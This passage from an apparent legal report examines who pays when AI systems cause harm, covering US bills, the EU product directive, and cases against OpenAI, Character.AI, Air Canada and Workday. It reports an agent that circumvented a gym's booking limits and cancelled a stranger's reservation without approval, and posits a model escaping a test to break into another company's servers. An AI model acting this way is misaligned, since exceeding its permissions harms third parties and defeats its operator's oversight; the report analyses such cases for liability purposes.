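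Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for AI, which he calls the behavioral malfunction doctrine. A victim who showed that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, though the jury could still decide for the developer. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

Courts would need to decide what counts as a malfunction. They could ask whether the behavior would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it, whether it violated what society clearly expects of a safe system, or whether it went against the developer's intentions. The behavior of the agent that allegedly hacked a fitness studio's booking system would probably count as a malfunction under all three tests. Wrong tax advice from a chatbot would be harder to classify. The developer did not intend it, but an honest mistake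 is not a crime, and most people know that chatbots make mistakes.

A falling flour barrel is good evidence of carelessness because a careful warehouse almost never drops one on anyone. An AI malfunction is weaker evidence, because nobody knows how to prevent malfunctions completely, and even careful developers release models that occasionally malfunction. The stronger version of the doctrine could therefore make developers pay in many cases where they did nothing wrong. The milder version is easier to defend, since it mainly saves victims the cost of an expert and gives developers a reason to keep good records of their testing.

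### When an AI system is a product

Product liability is the main alternative to negligence because it focuses on what the developer sold. But it applies only to products, and Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. If software is a service, the victim usually has to prove negligence.

A product can be defective in its manufacture, its design or its warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the design, such as one cracked bottle among thousands. These defects will be unusual in AI, because customers normally use identical copies of a model. A design defect affects every copy. Some courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and others ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design. For a companion chatbot used by teenagers, a safer design might end a conversation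 about self-harm and alert a parent. If the developer knew that long conversations weakened the chatbot's safeguards and told nobody, a victim could also claim inadequate warnings.

The best-known American ruling came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, over the suicide of her teenage son. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the court allowed the product claim because it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed.

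The ruling was important but preliminary. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether they would justify a remedy. The court did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the boy's death. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle the case along with four related ones from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, so no jury will decide what happened in *Garcia*. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling's reasoning about products.

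### Proposals in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would settle the question by making every AI system a product. In Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker. A claimant could win against a developer in any of four ways:

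| Claim | What the claimant would have to prove |
|---|---|
| Careless design | The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system. Usually the claimant must also identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk |
| Inadequate warning | The developer carelessly failed to warn of a risk that it knew about or should have foreseen |
| Broken promise | The developer made a specific promise about the system, and the system did not live up to it |
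| Dangerous defect | The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it. Taking every possible care is no defense |

Each claim also requires proof that the failure or defect caused the harm. The bill's definition of harm includes financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress, so it would close much of the gap that Ramakrishnan describes. The bill would also let a court infer a defect from the circumstances of an accident, much as his malfunction doctrine would let a jury infer carelessness. Developers could not avoid a claim by saying they did not expect a model's abilities, because the bill counts unexpected skills and behaviors as part of the design. They would not have to warn of obvious risks, but the bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18.

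The last claim in the table is for strict liability, but it is less severe than the rule for explosives because a claimant under this bill still has to prove a defect. A demolition firm has to pay for a cracked wall even if nothing was wrong with the dynamite. The bill would also do little for Hugging Face, since most of the bill's tests depend on a system's condition when the developer sold or distributed it.

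Drug and Device Law (2025), a blog by lawyers who defend manufacturers, criticizes the bill for treating disputed facts as settled. The bill's opening findings say that a chatbot exploited teenagers who then died, but as of December 2025 no court had decided who was liable in those cases. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill would apply to any suit begun after its enactment, even if the harm came earlier. A developer could therefore owe damages under rules that did not exist when it released the system. Operators would normally be liable only if they substantially modified or deliberately misused the system.

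Other proposals go further. Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, Targeted News Service reported. According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would make even developers that had taken reasonable care liable for harm by their agents. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). That would help people like the hospital patient, who never chose to use the system. A separate bill by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy focuses on developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

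The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill with a narrower form of strict liability. Victims would not have to prove a defect, but the bill would apply only to developers of the most advanced AI models and only when a model causes catastrophic harm. This restriction partly answers the objection about lost benefits, since ordinary rules would still govern smaller accidents. A companion bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) uses product liability and would treat the developer as the model's manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably.

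Republican drafts differ considerably on developer liability. One from March 2026 contains negligence, strict liability and warranty claims similar to those in the AI LEAD Act, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. The Fulcrum describes a federal policy framework with nearly the opposite position, that developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools and that Congress should avoid open-ended liability. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a duty of care for AI companies, which would come with power to block unsafe models but would override state AI laws.

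### The European rule

The European Union has already chosen product liability. Its Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Axios expects the directive to make it easier to get compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they must presume that the product was defective. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult, provided the victim shows that the claim is likely to be right. This resembles the malfunction doctrine, except that it concerns defects instead of carelessness.

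The directive gives consumers broad protection but is narrow in other ways. Only human beings can claim compensation under it, so a European company in Hugging Face's position could not. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data. It does not cover property used only for work, or any data used for work, even if the owner also uses the data privately. It also excludes free, open-source software that the developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A developer can usually escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defense could matter a great deal for AI, because developers often find out what a model can do only after they release it. Member states can remove the defense under certain conditions.

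Member states have to write the directive into national law by December 9, and victims will sue under those laws. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. The judge will have to interpret the country's existing law as closely to the directive as that law's wording allows, so the same accident could have different results in two countries.

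### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states say that ChatGPT has assisted with or failed to discourage violence and suicide, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

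These suits rely less on the four parts of negligence than the hospital patient's would. A state that accuses a company of misleading the public can compare what the company said with what it knew, and may not have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Florida's June lawsuit raises similar concerns, so courts in nine states may now consider many of the same claims and could disagree.

Private claimants have the harder task of connecting ChatGPT to a particular injury. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organization, and other lawyers filed four suits on October 14, in addition to a dozen earlier ones. California has combined many of those cases into one proceeding. A proposed class action over children's data began in federal court on October 13. An earlier suit, which First County Bank filed in December 2025, concerns a man who killed his mother. It alleges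 that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was conspiring against him. The mother was a bystander, so no warning to users would have protected her.

These are all allegations. OpenAI can dispute what ChatGPT told users, whether its safeguards were reasonable and whether the conversations contributed to the harm.

The last of these defenses is especially important when a user commits a crime. Forkast lists the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University among the cases behind a proposed Florida law on AI. A developer sued over a shooting can argue that the gunman chose to kill, and that he could have found the same information elsewhere. The first argument does not always succeed. A landlord who leaves the street door's lock broken may have to compensate a tenant whom an intruder attacks, because the lock was there to keep intruders out. Safeguards against helping people plan violence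 likewise exist because some users are violent. The second argument is strong if the chatbot only repeated facts from public websites, such as a building's opening hours, but much weaker if it helped the gunman choose a target or encouraged him to go ahead.

### Safety rules as evidence of care

Negligence depends on what a careful developer would do, and state safety laws are starting to produce evidence of that. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. New York's RAISE Act requires written safety protocols for similar dangers. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to a July 2026 briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the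 Bar on Frontier AI*.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to stop a test if a model tries to leave its isolated environment. The model tries on Monday, the test continues, and on Thursday the model breaks into another company's servers. The victim could show the jury the framework as evidence that the developer itself thought stopping was reasonable. If the developer had stopped the test as promised but the model had still escaped by a route nobody knew about, the framework would help the defense.

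Neither kind of evidence would usually be conclusive, because a company can promise more than ordinary care requires or follow a poor plan perfectly. Under the U.S. Senate bill, breaking an applicable safety rule would make a system defective with respect to the risks the rule covers, but a court could take compliance into account without having to accept it as a defense.

The state laws also focus on disasters. Under California's SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The escape in the example above would cause $500 million in damage, half that threshold. A framework that satisfies SB 53 may therefore contain little about risks that could ruin another company.

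A developer whose lawyers expect a jury to read its published framework may make it vague, replacing "we will stop the test" with "we will take appropriate action". Independent audits could help because an auditor can judge whether the action was appropriate. A federal draft called the Great American AI Act would extend published plans, incident reports and third-party audits to the whole country, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). It would also let the Secretary of Commerce set minimum standards, which would give courts a more definite benchmark for judging developers.

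### The case against heavier liability

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. A developer that has to pay for every mistake in medical advice may stop its chatbot from discussing medicine. Some patients would then miss useful warnings. They could not sue, because nobody can identify the people an unavailable product would have helped, so courts would hear only from people harmed by advice the chatbot gave.

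This is a good reason to limit strict liability, but not to give developers immunity. Negligence law already allows a developer to argue that a feature's benefits justify its risks. Some proposals would protect developers in exchange for openness. The RISE Act, a bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis, would require them to publish model specifications so that doctors and other professionals can judge the tools they use. PYMNTS reports that those professionals would remain responsible for their own advice. That arrangement makes sense when a trained professional checks the answer, but it offers much less to a teenager alone with a chatbot. Ball, a former White House AI adviser, has drafted a statute that would restrict state rules on how developers build models but keep ordinary state tort law.

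Opponents also worry that Chinese developers may overtake American ones if the Americans have to delay releases or buy expensive insurance. But a liability law can apply to every company that sells in the United States. Under the U.S. Senate bill, foreign developers would have to appoint a representative in the country to accept legal papers from claimants before offering their systems to Americans. Collecting damages from a company whose assets are in China would still be difficult, especially if people had downloaded its model. In other countries, American developers would bear a cost that their Chinese rivals might not. The competition argument is stronger against liability for every small error than against the $2 million safeguard, since a $500 million loss would also hurt the American economy.

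Ramakrishnan points out that liability, under negligence as well as stricter rules, can also discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. If an engineer writes a memo warning that a model may escape and the company carries on, the memo will help any future victim prove carelessness. A company that never asked the engineer to look has no such memo. Sabin's report of earlier warnings at OpenAI makes the company look worse, but a developer with poorer monitoring might not have received any warnings.

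Negligence law gives developers some reason to look for dangers, because they are responsible for those they should have discovered as well as those they knew about. But a jury can more easily understand that a developer ignored a memo warning of a danger than that it failed to run a test nobody thought of. Under strict liability, the memo matters less to a compensation claim because the victim does not have to prove fault. It could still affect punitive damages, and the developer would still have a reason to hide evidence that its model caused the harm.

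Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check that developers are looking for risks before anyone suffers harm. Under such a system, a company that decided not to test whether its model could escape would be breaking the rules even if the model never escaped.

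## What operators owe, and how loss is shared along the supply chain

A developer can test an AI agent for months and still not know that one hospital runs its intensive care alarms on the server the agent is about to restart. The hospital knows, or could easily find out. It also decides which systems the agent may access and whether anyone monitors it at night. If the restart leads to a patient's injury, and the developer was careful but the hospital was not, the patient's best claim is against the hospital. If both were careless, a court has to divide the loss between them.

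### Who counts as an operator

No single legal test identifies the operator. The main factors are who chose the use, who set the system's permissions, who could monitor and stop it, and who profited from it. If the hospital's own technicians installed the agent, all of these point to the hospital. If the hospital instead pays a contractor to run its network and the contractor brings in the agent, both could be operators, because the contractor sets the permissions and can stop the agent, while the hospital chose to outsource the work and benefits from it. If the contractor gave the agent access to the alarm server against the hospital's written instructions, the contractor would bear most of the blame.

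Control deserves more weight than profit. A cloud company earns money from every agent that runs on its computers but usually doesn't know what each one is for. A volunteer who runs an agent for a charity earns nothing and can still leave it unsupervised. Profit matters mainly because whoever gains from a risky activity can use the gains to pay for precautions and insurance.

Legislators differ on who counts as an operator, or "deployer." Under the AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, a deployer is anyone who uses or operates an AI system, even for personal purposes such as planning a holiday with a chatbot. The EU AI Act excludes personal, non-professional use. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, covers only those doing business in the state, and only when a system influences an important decision, such as one about hiring, lending or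 health care.

### What a careful operator does

A careful operator starts by choosing a suitable system. The hospital should ask whether the developer tested the agent on networks with medical equipment, and should not buy one meant for ordinary offices. It should then limit the agent's access by listing the machines the agent may restart and leaving the alarm server off the list. This takes almost no effort and prevents the accident even if the agent misbehaves.

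The hospital also needs someone who can supervise the agent and stop it. A technician who has to approve 400 actions a night will soon approve them without reading them, so it makes more sense to require approval only when a mistake would be hard to undo. Logs show the hospital what the agent did, and may be the patient's only evidence of what went wrong. If the agent does something dangerous, the hospital should tell the developer, because other hospitals may be running the same agent.

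In an American negligence case, a jury would decide afterwards whether the hospital had done enough of this. Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets duties in advance, but only for operators of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Colorado's law is even narrower. The table compares what the two laws require of an employer that uses AI to choose whom to interview.

| Duty | EU AI Act, Article 26 | Colorado |
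|---|---|---|
| Proper use | Follow the developer's instructions. Use relevant, representative data where the employer controls the data | No general duty of this kind |
| Supervision | Assign trained, competent people with the authority to oversee the system | Offer a rejected applicant a human review, where commercially reasonable |
| Records | Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where the employer controls them | Keep records showing compliance for at least three years |
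| Information for applicants | Tell them that the system is helping to decide about them | Give notice before using the system, and explain a rejection within 30 days |
| Danger | Suspend a system that may be unsafe, and report risks and serious incidents to the developer and the authorities | No reporting duty |

Colorado's rules apply to decisions made from January 1, 2027. They replace a stricter 2024 act and, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, drop its duty of care and its requirement to assess a system's impact. But their definition of human review is demanding. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to overrule the system, look at the underlying evidence, and not simply default to the system's output.

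The European duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Operators already have to support their staff's understanding of AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened that duty in July, after complaints that the original requirement to ensure AI literacy burdened smaller businesses.

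Neither law gives an injured person much direct help. In Europe, an operator that breaks Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher), but the victim receives none of it. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the state's new notice and review duties. A victim in either place has to rely on other law, though a missing log or an untrained supervisor may help prove carelessness.

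### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page stating the airline's actual policy, which was not to accept applications after the trip. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, applied for the reduced fare within the week, and did not get it. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

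In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay a customer C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had carelessly given the customer false information, in this case through its chatbot, and the customer had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

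Moffatt recovered a purely financial loss, which negligence law often leaves with the victim. Unlike the New York lender who relied on careless accountants, Moffatt was the airline's own customer. A stranger who saw a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and bought a ticket from another airline would have a much weaker claim.

The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada made little effort to defend itself. The airline did not say what kind of chatbot it was using, so Rivers never had to consider an operator whose chatbot gave a wrong answer despite thorough testing. He also did not need to ask who had built the chatbot. If an outside supplier had built it, Moffatt could still have claimed against the airline, which could then have tried to recover the money from the supplier.

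### Suing the supplier instead

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through software made by Workday, and every employer turned him down, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. In this report's terms, Workday is a developer and the employers are operators.

American discrimination law applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In this legal sense, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf and under their control, such as a recruitment firm, whether or not AI is involved. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Mobley had plausibly described Workday as its customers' agent. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), Lin reasoned that employers had handed Workday part of a traditional hiring function, and that its software allegedly took part in decisions by recommending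 some applicants and rejecting others. A spreadsheet maker would not be an agent merely because an employer used its product to remove every applicant over forty.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, but she let Mobley pursue a disparate impact claim. Under that theory, a hiring practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if no one intended to discriminate.

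Chang argues that Workday can be an employer's agent even though employers cannot see how its software scores people. The law requires only a right of control, he says, even if the employer seldom uses it, and employers can switch features off, overrule the results or cancel the contract. In his view, the supplier's role depends on how much weight recruiters give the software's output. If they are free to reject a recommendation but almost never do, the supplier is in effect making the decision. Chang also thinks Lin's ruling can survive the federal government's January 2025 withdrawal of its guidance on AI in hiring, because the ruling depends on the ordinary legal meaning of "agent" rather than on that guidance.

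Lin's later rulings have mostly favored the applicants. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed older applicants across the country to join the age claim. On June 22, 2026, she allowed claims under California law to proceed. She held that an agent in California is directly liable for its own part in discrimination, so the claim against Workday does not depend on its customers' liability, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claim.

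More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On November 10, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which it says could cover millions of applicants. Workday argues there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says recruiters at each employer make the decisions, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

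Workday points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used the disputed features and nearly 500 that did not. This makes it harder to blame the software for any particular rejection. But most applications fail, so these reports cannot show whether older people failed more often when the features were on. Finding out would require comparing rejection rates by age, and Workday says the data the applicants obtained does not include ages.

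If Mobley wins, rejected applicants could still sue the employers for their hiring decisions, so Lin's ruling gives victims an additional defendant.

### When the operator takes the developer's place

The U.S. Senate's bill would keep operators out of many cases. An operator would be liable as if it were the developer if it made a "substantial modification" that caused harm. Such a modification is a deliberate change to the system's purpose, function or design that the developer neither authorized nor could reasonably have anticipated. Turning a hospital's scheduling agent into one that chose drug doses would probably qualify, but only adding a filter to reduce risk would not.

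An operator would also be liable for harm it caused by intentionally using a system contrary to the developer's intended use, for example by using a photo-sorting app to identify shoplifters. If the developer had not stated an intended use, a court would infer one from how and to whom the developer distributed the system.

Under the bill's most unusual rule, if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's reach, the operator may be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. The operator could then claim the money back from the developer, but that claim would not be worth much. If the developer is in the case and able to pay, the court would have to dismiss from the case an operator that had neither modified nor misused the system. These rules would give operators a good reason to buy from developers that are solvent and easy to sue.

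The bill does not cover an operator that is merely careless. A hospital that gives a network agent access to its alarm server has neither misused nor modified the agent. An injured patient would have to sue the hospital under state negligence law, which the bill leaves in place unless the two conflict.

Because a deployer can be someone using a system for personal purposes, the stand-in rule could also make a person at home owe whatever a bankrupt developer would have owed. Limiting the rule to businesses would avoid this problem.

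### The fitness class

An Australian publicly known as Andrew made two requests of OpenClaw, the agent that allegedly hacked a fitness-class booking system for him, according to ACS's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. When he asked it to book his morning workouts, it reportedly got around the gym's limits and booked classes months ahead. He then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reported that the agent only then removed a stranger, using a flaw that let one customer cancel another's reservation. Australia's cyber agency, ASD (2026), noted that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

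Andrew was probably the agent's operator as well as the user who made the request. People normally install OpenClaw themselves and connect it to their own accounts, so he probably chose what the agent could reach and was able to switch it off. He would then count as a keeper with respect to the agent's access, but not its training.

His first request was innocent, since few people would expect an assistant to break a gym's rules. By the second, the agent had gone around a booking limit. If Andrew had noticed, he was in much the same position as the owner of a dog that has bitten someone. He could have told the agent to ask him before changing anyone else's booking. ASD similarly advises people to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to approve their actions, particularly when they may affect other people.

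Others may share the blame. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) reported that Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, had said months earlier that the tool and its security were unfinished. His public warning helps counter a claim that users weren't told about the danger, but it is also evidence that he knew of it. A different company may have trained the underlying model. Whoever built the booking system had failed to make it check whether customers were canceling their own reservations. If that business sued Andrew for the cost of repairs, its own carelessness would probably reduce its damages.

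The stranger lost only a place in a queue, so a lawsuit would hardly be worth the filing fee. If the same thing happened on a surgical waiting list, someone could die. An operator should therefore be much more careful about giving an agent access to a hospital's waiting list than to a gym's.

### Sharing a $10 million loss

Suppose an AI agent causes a $10 million loss, and a court finds the developer 60% at fault, the operator 30% and the user 10%. If all three can pay, the developer pays $6 million, the operator $3 million and the user $1 million. If the operator is insolvent and pays nothing, someone else has to bear its $3 million share, and there are two main legal rules for deciding who.

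Under separate liability, each party owes only its own share. Under joint liability, which lawyers usually call "joint and several", the victim can collect the full sum from any one party, and whoever pays can then claim from the others. The table assumes that the developer and the user divide the missing $3 million in proportion to their fault, a ratio of 6 to 1.

| | Separate liability | Joint liability |
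|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | $6 million | About $8.6 million |
| Operator pays | Nothing | Nothing |
| User pays | $1 million | About $1.4 million |
| Victim receives | $7 million | $10 million |

If the user is an ordinary person who cannot pay $1 million, the victim gets only $6 million under separate liability. Under joint liability, the developer pays the whole $10 million.

Joint liability is easy to defend when the choice is between an innocent victim and a careless developer. The developer also chose to do business with the operator and could have insisted that it carry insurance. But the rule is harsh on the user, who might owe the full $10 million for a tenth of the fault. Some American states compromise. In Texas, for example, a defendant normally owes the whole sum only if it was more than 50% at fault. The developer here could owe $10 million, but the user would owe at most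 $1 million. If the shares were 45%, 45% and 10%, nobody would owe the whole sum, and the victim would again bear the share of any defendant that went bankrupt.

Colorado's new law requires courts to divide fault for AI discrimination between developers and operators, and allows joint liability only where existing law does. The U.S. Senate's bill is harder to interpret because it would make a developer and an operator that both contributed to the harm "jointly and severally liable", but only for the portion that each one caused. Read literally, that limit cancels the joint liability, and a victim of an insolvent operator could not recover the operator's unpaid share from the developer.

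### Contracts that move the loss

Companies often agree in advance who will bear a loss. In an indemnity, one company promises to reimburse another for what the other has to pay victims. If the operator in the example had indemnified the developer and everyone could pay, the victim would still receive $10 million. But the operator would reimburse the developer's $6 million, so it would bear $9 million in all and the developer nothing. If the operator was insolvent, the developer would have to pay without being reimbursed.

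Other contracts cap what a developer owes its customer. A hospital that pays $50,000 a year for an agent might agree that the developer will never owe it more than one year's fees. If the hospital then pays a patient $10 million because of a flaw in the agent, it can recover only $50,000 from the developer. The patient never signed the contract, so they can still sue the developer directly.

A contract can hurt a victim more if they are also the customer. Air Canada relied on its tariff terms against Moffatt, but lost that argument because it never gave the tribunal the relevant text. The decision therefore leaves open whether a clear term would have protected the airline.

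Chang considers indemnities useful. The law determines who is liable to the victim, and the companies then negotiate over who should bear the cost. This works reasonably well when a software company deals with a bank that has its own lawyers, but a small clinic usually has to accept the developer's standard terms. An indemnity can also make accidents more likely, because a developer that expects its customers to reimburse it has less reason to test its system.

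Colorado has rejected this approach in discrimination cases. A contract term will be void if it relieves a developer or operator of liability for its own discriminatory acts in using AI for important decisions, although both may still buy insurance. The rule has an exception for a developer that supplied the required documentation and whose customer used the system in a way the developer never intended. The U.S. Senate's bill is broader and would bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with operators.

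### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that training produced, so anyone can run the model on their own computers. After that, the developer can't see how people use the model, correct their copies or switch them off. The operator is then responsible for supervising the model, because nobody else can.

Chang concludes that the publisher of an open model is not the agent of an employer who downloads it and uses it to screen applicants, because the employer has not delegated anything to the publisher. The publisher may still have been careless in releasing the model. Its main chance to take care is before publication, when it can test what the model will do after someone removes its safeguards.

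An EU ban in force since December 2, 2026 divides responsibility between developers and operators. It prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban covers developers that intend their systems to produce such material, and those whose systems foreseeably produce it because they lack reasonable safeguards. Operators break the rule only if they use a system to produce such material. If people get around the safeguards, the developer's obligations depend partly on how it released the system, including whether it was open-source.

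The American bill fits open models less well. Suppose an operator retrains one so that it no longer refuses to write malicious software. Under the bill, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the developer authorized it or could reasonably have anticipated it. Open licenses often allow modification, and developers know that some people strip out safeguards, so the developer might remain liable for a version it never saw. Developers could respond by publishing fewer models, or by writing unenforceable licenses that forbid specific changes.

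The stand-in rule creates the opposite problem for a small business that builds an agent on a free model from abroad. If the court cannot reach the foreign developer, the business may owe everything the developer would have owed, even though it could not have inspected how the model was trained. The business could reduce this risk by choosing a model whose developer the court can reach, but it would probably have to pay for one.

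### Who should pay first

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility. She thinks companies that host or deploy models should share liability when their choices contribute to the harm. The argument for starting with developers is strongest when every copy of a model has the same flaw. If the developer could fix the flaw for $1 million, but each of its 1,000 customers would have to spend $20,000 to guard against it, leaving the problem to the customers would cost $20 million instead of $1 million. The developer also has the test results and can spread the cost of accidents over all its customers through its prices.

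The argument for starting with operators is strongest when the danger comes from local circumstances. A hospital technician can spend an afternoon listing the servers that keep patients alive, but the developer would have to inspect every customer's network. If developers had to pay for such accidents, careful hospitals would pay higher prices to cover careless ones. Operators also decide whether to use AI at all, and they are often easier to find. Moffatt, for example, knew that the chatbot was on Air Canada's website but had no reason to know who made it.

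Developers should pay first for harm from behavior common to every copy of a model, and operators should pay first for harm from how they set it up. Victims often can't tell which kind of harm they suffered. A rejected job applicant sees only an email, and doesn't know whether the software's training or the employer's settings caused the rejection. Both companies have records that could help answer this, so it is fairer to let the applicant sue both and have the companies argue about their shares than to make the applicant guess which one to sue.

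## Counting an AI system's acts and intentions as the company's

Before dividing a loss between a developer and an operator, a court has to find that each did something wrong. For negligence, it can look at how a company tested, supervised or released its system. But most serious crimes, and some civil wrongs such as fraud, also require the defendant to have known or intended something, and a company has no mind. Courts therefore use rules of attribution, which determine when someone's act or state of mind counts as the company's. Courts and legislatures developed these rules for companies staffed by people.

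### How a company can intend something

American federal courts use the broadest rule, under which a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime as part of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. In 1909 the Supreme Court upheld the New York Central railroad's conviction for giving sugar shippers rebates that a federal statute prohibited, rejecting its argument that a company could not commit a crime. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes the decision as extending vicarious liability to criminal law. The rule covers even quite junior employees, and it is usually no defense that the company had forbidden the act. In 1972 an appeals court upheld Hilton Hotels' conviction over a purchasing agent who had threatened to boycott a supplier, even though his manager had told him not to.

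British courts traditionally counted only the acts and intentions of a company's most senior people as the company's own. In 1971 the House of Lords heard a case about a Tesco supermarket that had advertised cheap washing powder but charged a customer the full price, because the shop's manager had not checked the shelves. The judges held that the manager's mistake was not Tesco's, since he was not part of the company's "directing mind". This made large companies harder to convict than small shops run by their owners, because the directors of a national chain rarely check the shelves themselves.

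In 2023 Parliament widened the rule for economic crimes such as fraud and bribery. A company is now guilty if a senior manager commits one of these crimes while acting within their authority. A senior manager can be anyone who plays a significant role in running a substantial part of the business. In 2025 the government proposed applying the same rule to all crimes.

Courts can also combine what several employees knew. The Bank of New England had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, but it filed no reports on a customer who repeatedly withdrew more than that by handing a teller several smaller checks at once. In 1987 an appeals court held that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them, even if one employee knew about the withdrawals and only another knew the reporting rule. American courts have been much less willing to combine intentions. If one employee wants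 to sell a product and another knows that it doesn't work, the company does not necessarily intend to defraud its customers.

### Why the rules stall

Suppose that an AI agent handles a hotel's purchasing and makes the same threat as Hilton's employee, although nobody told it to. The American rule would apply as follows:

1. Someone must have committed the crime, with the intention that the crime requires. The agent made the threat, but it is not a legal person and cannot commit a crime. The hotel's staff are legal persons, but none of them intended to threaten anyone.
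2. That person must work for the company. In law, the agent is the company's property or a service it pays for, not its employee.
3. The person must have acted as part of the job and partly for the company's benefit. The agent did, but since nobody committed a crime at the first step, there is no crime to count as the company's.

This gap does not arise if somebody did intend the threat. A poisoner who gets an unsuspecting child to deliver the drink is guilty of murder, and a manager who tells an AI agent to threaten a supplier is guilty of the threat on the same principle. The company is then guilty through the manager.

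The British rule fails at the same first step because it requires a human being to have committed the crime. Replacing directors with senior managers may increase the number of people who can make a company guilty from ten to two hundred, but one of them must still have committed the crime.

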